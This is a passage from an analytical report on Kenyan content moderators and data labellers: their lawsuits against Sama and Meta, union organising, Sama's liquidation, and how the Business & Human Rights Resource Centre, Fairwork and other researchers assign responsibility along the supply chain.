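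In April 2026, the Kenyan court refused Sama's request to dismiss an amended version of Motaung's petition, and told both Sama and Meta to answer it. It also ordered several witnesses, including Meta director Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported this procedural decision on 22 April. Five days later, allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026) reported that the court had "ruled in favour" of 187 moderators in a case over alleged labour rights violations. It was probably describing the same decision, not a ruling on the alleged violations.

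In her affidavit, O'Hanlon said that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The second claim contradicts Ongaya's account of SRT. In cross-examination, the moderators can ask what Meta could see and who used the data. Mutemi said the ruling made a full hearing possible, but Capital Business gave no date for one. On 17 November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) still treated the question of who was accountable as unresolved.

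### Organising after Motaung

Kenya's constitution gives every worker the right to form and join a union, and every union the right to bargain collectively. Motaung's attempt to organise a union at Sama ended with his dismissal. In May 2023, more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI founded the African Content Moderators Union, with support from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya. The Centre describes the new union as the continent's first for content moderators.

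The Centre records the union's founding, but no recognition by an employer and no collective agreement. Recognition would be difficult to win because Kenya's Labour Relations Act requires an employer to recognise a union only if it represents a simple majority of the employer's eligible workers. The founders were spread across several clients' projects, and many of the people most willing to organise had already lost their jobs at Sama. A union with 150 committed members could therefore still fall well short of a majority at any one company.

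Kenya's data labellers have formed their own body, the Data Labelers Association. Online platforms such as Remotasks treat the labellers who find work through them as freelancers, so these workers would first have to establish that they had an employer to bargain with.

A recent case from another industry may help people who work for outsourcing firms. The Standard's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (2026) reported that on 11 June the labour court upheld outsourced workers' right to join a union of their choice. The dispute involved an agricultural workers' union, so moderators would still have to show that the reasoning applied to them. The right to join a union also wouldn't by itself make a client such as Meta negotiate over pay.

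### Sama's liquidation

By then Sama was already shrinking. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI systems, records that Meta paused the work after the smart glasses reports and then ended the contract. The sequence is consistent with both the allegation of retaliation and an ordinary decision to drop a supplier during a scandal.

According to Capital FM, Sama said it had tried to keep the work and that its 1,108 redundancy notices followed section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that the company also said it would continue its core business of data annotation and model evaluation. Less than seven months later, on 9 November, Perrigo reported that Sama was liquidating and had cited lawsuits in its letter to creditors. The lawsuits may well have been expensive, but Sama had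 also just lost the contract that supported more than a thousand jobs.

In a liquidation, a liquidator sells the company's assets and pays its creditors in an order set by law. Creditors without security over the assets often recover only part of what they are owed. The moderators are in a weaker position than those creditors because Sama disputes their claim and they have no judgment against it. If a Kenyan court orders the liquidation, the Insolvency Act also requires them to get the court's approval before they continue suing the company. The defendant in both cases is Sama's Kenyan subsidiary, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, so the effect on the moderators depends largely on whether that company is being liquidated or only its American parent.

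Liquidation can also be slow. allAfrica's *Kenya: Banda Homes Creditors Set for Fresh Meeting* (2026) described the liquidation of an unrelated property company in Nairobi. The insolvency case was filed in 2021, and creditors were due to meet again in November 2026. The meeting notice gave no estimate of how much money they might recover.

Reports differ on how much the moderators in the mass dismissal case sought. An Associated Press report in Newsday said they wanted $1.6 billion. Nothias gives 1.6 billion as the size of the fund sought in a separate lawsuit over Facebook's role in Ethiopia's civil war, so the report may have confused the two cases. Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* put the moderators' claim at 25.9 billion Kenyan shillings, or roughly $200 million.

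In another suit, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Samasource Kenya, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who disobeyed. The claim averages 120 million shillings a person. One moderator's 2021 offer letter from Sama gave gross pay of 60,000 shillings a month, and earning 120 million at that rate would take more than 160 years, so the claimants are asking for far more than lost wages. They are unlikely to recover that much from Samasource Kenya, which is in liquidation. To be paid in full, they will probably have to prove that Meta is liable too.

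## How does the Centre assign responsibility along the supply chain, and does other evidence support it?

The Centre uses a looser test of responsibility than a court does. In its migrant worker database, it can link buyers as well as employers to an allegation, so a report about an outsourcing firm can also count against the client. A court would have to decide what the law required of each company before it could hold Meta liable for what happened at Sama. In a 2026 press release, *New data reveals almost 600 companies linked to severe migrant worker abuse*, the Centre's researcher Catriona Fraser argued that the largest multinationals have the "power and responsibility" to drive change. She called on companies to carry out human rights due diligence, but did not ask for a law requiring it.

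Such a link doesn't show how much responsibility a client bears. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a client that contributed to a supplier's abuse has greater responsibilities than one merely linked to it, but the database does not make this distinction. To show that a client contributed, someone would need evidence that its prices, targets or rules helped cause the harm.

### Which data workers do the trackers and reports cover?

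The flag on Sama's profile seems to refer to the migrant worker tracker, because the Centre's profile has a section with that heading. The tracker covers people who work in a country where they are not nationals, including refugees. Sama employed mostly East Africans in East Africa, but many of its moderators fit this definition because Sama brought them to Nairobi from countries such as Ethiopia and South Africa to review posts from across the continent. The tracker also has a category for workers who arrive to find that the job is not what the employer promised, which is close to what Motaung and Lemma allege about Sama's call centre advertisements.

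The category leaves out a Kenyan who labelled text for OpenAI in Nairobi and a Filipino who works for Remotasks at home. The Centre's methodology also excludes people who move within their own country, but its tracker page says that an allegation involving internal migrants is enough to list a company.

Most of Sama's staff probably fall outside the tracker because they aren't migrants. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), a study of Sama by researchers at Essex and Oxford, draws on interviews with 46 workers and managers: 19 Kenyans, 17 Ugandans and 10 people of other nationalities. The sample wasn't random, and Ugandans working in Nairobi would count as migrants, so these numbers are a rough guide.

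The Centre's July 2025 report on gendered harms in technology, *By design or by default*, doesn't seem to fill the gap. According to the Centre's summary, the Centre and the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on social issues, analysed more than 200 allegations from 2014 to 2024 against 11 companies. The 11 did not include Sama or OpenAI. About 57% of the allegations concerned users and communities and 39% concerned the companies' own operations, which leaves about 4% for suppliers and everything else. Neither the summary nor the press release, *Biggest names in tech fail to address systemic harms*, mentions data workers.

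Workers had already told Muldoon and colleagues, in research published in December 2023, that some Sama managers offered women jobs in return for sex, and that managers sent pregnant employees home without work shortly before their due date to avoid paying maternity leave. Meta, one of Sama's clients, had the most allegations in the Centre's report, with 57. The Centre asked all 11 companies to comment before publication, but only Foxconn and Samsung answered, according to its *Tech companies respond to allegations of gender-based harm*.

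### The case for outsourcing as poverty reduction

Sama's founder, Leila Janah, argued that a steady job would do more for poor people than expensive aid programmes. The company told Muldoon and colleagues that 70% of the people it hired in Nairobi under this policy had been living on less than $1.90 a day. It also advertised that workers' earnings rose 3.6-fold on average when they joined.

The randomised trial found a much smaller gain than Sama did: 37%, or 40% in the earlier version that Muldoon and colleagues cite. Sama compared its workers' earnings before and after they joined, but many had been out of work when they applied, and some would have found another job anyway. The trial allowed for this by following a comparison group. It may understate the benefit of working at Sama, since a referral did not guarantee a job. Even 37% is a large gain for a poor household, and any fair account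 of the company has to include it.

Janah also defended Sama's pay, telling the BBC in 2018 that paying much more would distort local labour markets and could push up the cost of food and housing. Her argument is most plausible in places like Gulu in northern Uganda, a city of about 200,000 where Sama was one of the largest formal employers. But by 2025 Sama had only about 300 workers in all of Uganda. Most of its staff were in Nairobi, a city of more than four million, where one firm's wages are unlikely to affect rents.

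The argument also doesn't explain why Sama paid some people less than its own estimate of a living wage. That estimate was 27,469 shillings a month, about $200, for Kenya in 2022. Muldoon and colleagues saw a payslip showing base pay of 23,805 shillings, 13% less. A senior manager told them that all workers reached the living wage once the company counted benefits and average bonuses.

A better defence of low pay is that clients can take their work elsewhere. Muldoon and colleagues point out that small differences in cost can move a contract across the world, so a supplier that raises wages when its competitors don't may lose the jobs. If that is right, lasting improvements depend largely on what clients are willing to pay for, which supports the Centre's focus on clients.

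### What researchers found at Sama

Muldoon and colleagues visited two Sama centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu in April and May 2023, at the company's invitation. Sama arranged most of the interviews and held them in its own meeting rooms, which probably biased the answers in the company's favour. The researchers also found current and former workers independently. Some of these had lost their jobs when Sama closed its moderation business or during attempts to form a union, so they had more reason to be critical.

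Senior managers said most employees were probably on yearly contracts, but most of the workers interviewed had contracts of one or three months. Sama put people "on the bench" without pay between projects, sometimes for months. Some workers who missed their targets stayed late or came in on Saturdays for five or six unpaid hours. Even so, many workers were grateful for the job, and those who had worked for other outsourcing firms considered Sama one of the better employers.

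The study also reports that some of the better conditions at Sama existed because clients had asked for them, which shows that clients could raise standards. Managers at several levels felt they had to enforce strict discipline because they believed clients would demand it. The managers' account is weaker evidence that clients caused the bad conditions, because the managers had a reason to blame the clients.

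Muldoon and colleagues wanted regulators to pressure clients too, and cited Germany's Supply Chain Act, which required companies to look for human rights risks among their suppliers, with fines of up to €8 million. From 2024 the Act covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany, so it could more easily apply to a German carmaker that buys labelled images than to a company like OpenAI. *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ, favours enforceable cross-border rules, with mandatory disclosure and due diligence, because the experts it drew on considered national or voluntary measures inadequate on their own.

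The 2023 fieldwork was part of Fairwork, a research project that scores companies out of ten on five principles. Each principle is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only if it has earned the first. A missing point means Fairwork lacked enough evidence that the company met the standard, not necessarily that the company broke it. Fairwork (2025) published a follow-up assessment in December 2025.

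| Principle | August 2023 | December 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Sama's Fairwork score rose from zero to five within months because the company gave Fairwork more evidence and reported 24 changes. The score later fell to three under a stricter standard, so the fall does not mean that conditions got worse. In 2023 Fairwork gave points partly for promises, but in 2025 it counted only existing policies and practices, or promises that had led to real improvements. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes.

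Muldoon and colleagues listed one-year contracts among the changes Sama had made, and wrote that follow-up conversations with some workers had confirmed them. Two years later, Fairwork found that Sama still had not made one-year contracts the default, though it had tied contracts more closely to the length of projects. Sama also still left workers unpaid between projects.

The second point for pay required a living wage. Sama said it used the Anker method, a standard way of estimating what a worker and their family need, but Fairwork found that Sama's calculation left dependants out of the food costs. During the assessment, Sama raised its minimum monthly pay in Kenya by about 2%, to 30,805 shillings ($238). Fairwork judged this to be below independent living wage estimates that included dependants.

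Sama agreed to take part in the second assessment but did not let Fairwork visit its sites or survey the whole workforce. Fairwork instead interviewed 32 workers, whom it found through unions, worker organisations, other contacts and social media. People with complaints may have been more likely to come forward, so we can't tell from the interviews how common the problems were. Both assessments took place after Sama had stopped moderating content, so they are better evidence about labelling than about the moderators' claims in court.

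Fairwork recorded another 22 changes or commitments in 2025, including pay for compulsory meetings. But four months after the report came out, Sama began mass redundancies after losing Meta's contract. Improvements at a supplier do little for workers who lose their jobs when the client leaves. Fairwork now also offers certification to clients that write its standards into their contracts with suppliers.

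### Tracing the supply chain through personal data

The Rest of World report that the Centre posted in April 2025 was based on a project by the African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.IO, a Swiss non-profit. Five former workers, three from Teleperformance and two from Sama, had asked for the personal data their employers held about them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally gives a company a month to provide a copy. The workers relied on this law because Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama had an office in the Netherlands.

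*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), which the workers' union representatives co-wrote, reports that both firms at first replied that Kenyan law applied. The firms provided some of the data only after the workers persisted. This does not prove that the GDPR gave the workers a right to the data. The regulation covers data that a company processes in the context of a European office's activities, and no court has decided whether the Dutch office was connected closely enough to Sama's staff records in Nairobi for the GDPR to apply.

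Kauna Malgwi's request to Facebook showed that Sama had passed on her data, which is the clearest evidence of a link to a client. This fits the moderators' claim that Meta monitored them, but sharing data doesn't make a client the employer. The Centre's extracts from Rest of World show that Teleperformance, unlike Sama and Meta, answered the reporters. It said it had contacted the workers within 14 days and advised them about Kenya's Data Protection Act. The reply doesn't address a complaint from one of them, Richard Mathenge, that the company had sent him very little, some of which he couldn't open.

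Hiring documents support part of the moderators' account of how the firms recruited them. Two Teleperformance workers had contracts or letters describing them as customer service representatives, though both also moderated content. One Sama worker received a job description that never used the words "content moderation" and did not warn about traumatic material. However, Sama's offer letters used the title "Content Moderator", so the company did not hide the name of the job from everyone.

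Sama's non-disclosure agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, and lasted for five years after the job ended. One worker's copy was missing a page containing eight of the 17 clauses, and the worker got the full version only after asking again. The study included only five people, so it can show that such agreements exist but not how many workers signed similar ones.

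The same team tried to map the whole industry in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026). Using company websites and the union members' knowledge, they identified 17 firms, ten of which had active operations in Africa, across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Many of these firms also run call centres, so an office in a country does not prove that anyone labels data or moderates content there.

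Some of the staff numbers are clearly wrong. The paper lists Africashore, one of the firms, as having more than three million employees. Its figures of 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya look like the parent companies' worldwide totals. These errors do not affect the count of countries, but they make the paper unreliable for estimating how many data workers there are. The researchers had client information for only seven of the 17 firms, so the map is least complete on the links between firms and clients, which matter most for assigning responsibility.

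They also surveyed 81 current and former data workers, whom the union reached through its own network. Of the 62 who reported their actual hours, 38 worked more than eight hours a day, and 52 of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work feared reprisals for speaking up. But 83% of the sample were unemployed, and most of those who gave an employer or location had worked for Sama and lived in Kenya. The survey is therefore mainly evidence about former Sama workers in Kenya, not about data work across 43 countries.

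### How the Centre's sources shape its record

The Centre's main contribution is to collect reports that would otherwise remain scattered. Someone who looks up Sama can find the lawsuits, the TIME investigation and the redundancies without knowing who published each story. When a report names the client, the Centre can also file the case under the client's name, which is useful because confidentiality clauses discourage workers in this industry from saying whose product they work on.

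But the Centre can link a buyer to a case only if the original source names the buyer. A client that keeps its name out of the press may not appear, even if it treats its suppliers worse than Meta does. The database also relies mainly on English-language sources, and the Centre acknowledges that it under-represents places where the press and campaigners are less free. Kenya has active journalists, campaign groups and courts, which may be one reason so much of the record on data workers comes from there.

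The results for 2025 suggest that famous brands also attract more attention. Meta, Adidas, Levi Strauss, LVMH and VF Corporation had the most cases of alleged abuse of migrant workers. None is a food or construction company, though food and agriculture (237 cases) and construction (121) were the sectors with the most cases. This may be partly because those sectors have many small employers, which spreads the cases over more companies. The press release doesn't give the number of Meta's cases that involved moderators, so Meta's place on the list doesn't measure how it treats data workers.

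Sama's profile also lists indicators such as whether the company has a human rights policy or belongs to the UN Global Compact. None measures wages, the length of contracts or whether the company recognises a union. This omission matters because, according to Fairwork's 2025 report, Sama had adopted a policy on freedom of association but had not recognised any independent workers' body. Workers also told the researchers they were afraid to organise.
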